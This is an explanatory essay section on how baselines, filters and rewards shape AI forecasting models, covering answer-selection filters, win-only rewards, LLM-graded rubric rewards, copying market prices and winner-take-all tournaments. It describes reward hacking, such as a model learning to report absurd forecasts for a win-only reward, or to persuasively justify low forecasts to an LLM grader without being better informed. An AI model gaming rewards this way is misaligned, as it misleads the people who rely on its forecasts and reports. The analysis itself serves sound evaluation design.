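A baseline can change what a model learns if developers use it to select answers. Halawi and colleagues had language models answer old questions many times and kept the answers that scored better than the crowd's forecast. Because such a filter can encourage overconfidence, they dropped answers more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast. They then trained GPT-4 to imitate the remaining answers.

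The filter removes exact copies of the crowd's forecast, which can never beat it. However, it counts how often a forecast wins, regardless of the margin. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 10%, and a model with no further knowledge answers 5% half the time and 15% the other half. The filter keeps the 5% answers if the event doesn't happen and the 15% answers if it does. Since "no" comes nine times as often, the kept answers average 6%, although the true chance is 10%. Even if the true chance were 30%, they would average only 8%. The 15-point limit keeps the error small in one round of training, but repeated rounds could push the forecasts lower each time.

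A low constant forecast can also pass this filter. When the crowd correctly gives a 20% chance, a forecast of 10% scores better than the crowd's 80% of the time, even though its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01.

Rewards that count only wins have the same weakness. Suppose the price and the true chance are both 10%:

- With a fixed bonus for beating the price, any forecast below 10% earns the bonus 90% of the time, while an honest 10% never earns it.
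- With a reward equal to the size of each win and no penalty for losses, reporting 0% earns 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 on average. Reporting 100% earns 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the best report is the most absurd one.

MacKay's general rule for paying weather forecasters is that a bonus must be proportional to a proper score and not depend on reaching a threshold.

### Rewarding the research instead of the outcome

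*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, DeepForecaster, to search for evidence and forecast events, and uses the market as a baseline only in testing. Its measure "Alpha" is the market's average Brier score minus the model's. On 126 Polymarket questions, the market scored 0.134 and every model did worse, so all had negative Alphas. The best version of DeepForecaster had −0.012 and GPT-5.5 had −0.071. Because all the models answered the same questions, Alpha ranks them in the same order as their Brier scores.

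The training reward comes from another language model, GLM-5.2, which grades the search, the evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probabilities and the record of earlier findings. Fabricated facts and other serious violations earn −1. Because the reward uses neither the market price nor the outcome, a long run of "no" outcomes cannot train the model to give lower forecasts. Chai and colleagues chose this approach partly because, in 150 research attempts by leading models, predictions were correct about as often when the reasoning contained errors as when it didn't.

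This puts into practice Lee and colleagues' untested suggestion of rewarding good reasoning, and the results are mixed. Training with PPO improved Alpha from −0.028 to −0.012, while GRPO improved it only to −0.026. In a simpler set-up that gave one grade to the whole attempt, Alpha started at −0.087, and PPO worsened it to −0.104 while GRPO improved it to −0.028. There were only 126 questions, all from one week, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The reward also depends on the grader's judgement, so a model might learn to justify a low forecast persuasively without becoming better informed.

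### Copying as the new trivial forecast

If the prompt includes a market price, copying that price can replace the constant forecast as the trivial strategy. Departing from a correct price by d lowers the reward by d² on average, so a model with no extra information gets the best reward by repeating the price. ForecastBench's figures suggest that models would easily learn to do this, since the models it tested scored worse than the price they had been shown.

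Developers can withhold the market price from the model and use it only for scoring. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment for forecasting models, does this. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the market gave it. A forecast of 20% when the market gives 10% scores 0.69 if the event happens and −0.12 if it doesn't.

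Withholding the market price from a model is harder when the model can search the web. In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system matched but did not beat the market in forecasting American interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations.

### Gambling for first place

Even a proper score gives the wrong incentive if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose 20 forecasters face ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 10%. Nineteen honestly answer 10% every time, and one always answers 0%. The 0% forecaster has a worse expected Brier score, 0.10 instead of 0.09, but wins alone if none of the ten events happens, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. Answering honestly could only have led to a tie for first place. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the ranking, so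 the incentive remains. Adding more questions reduces it, and with 100 questions the 0% forecaster would beat the others only about 2% of the time.

MacKay describes the opposite tactic in a football forecasting tournament at the University of York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting throughout. MacKay recommends that all forecasts be due before the tournament starts, so that nobody can adapt to the standings. An early deadline doesn't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and publicising the one that happens to come first.
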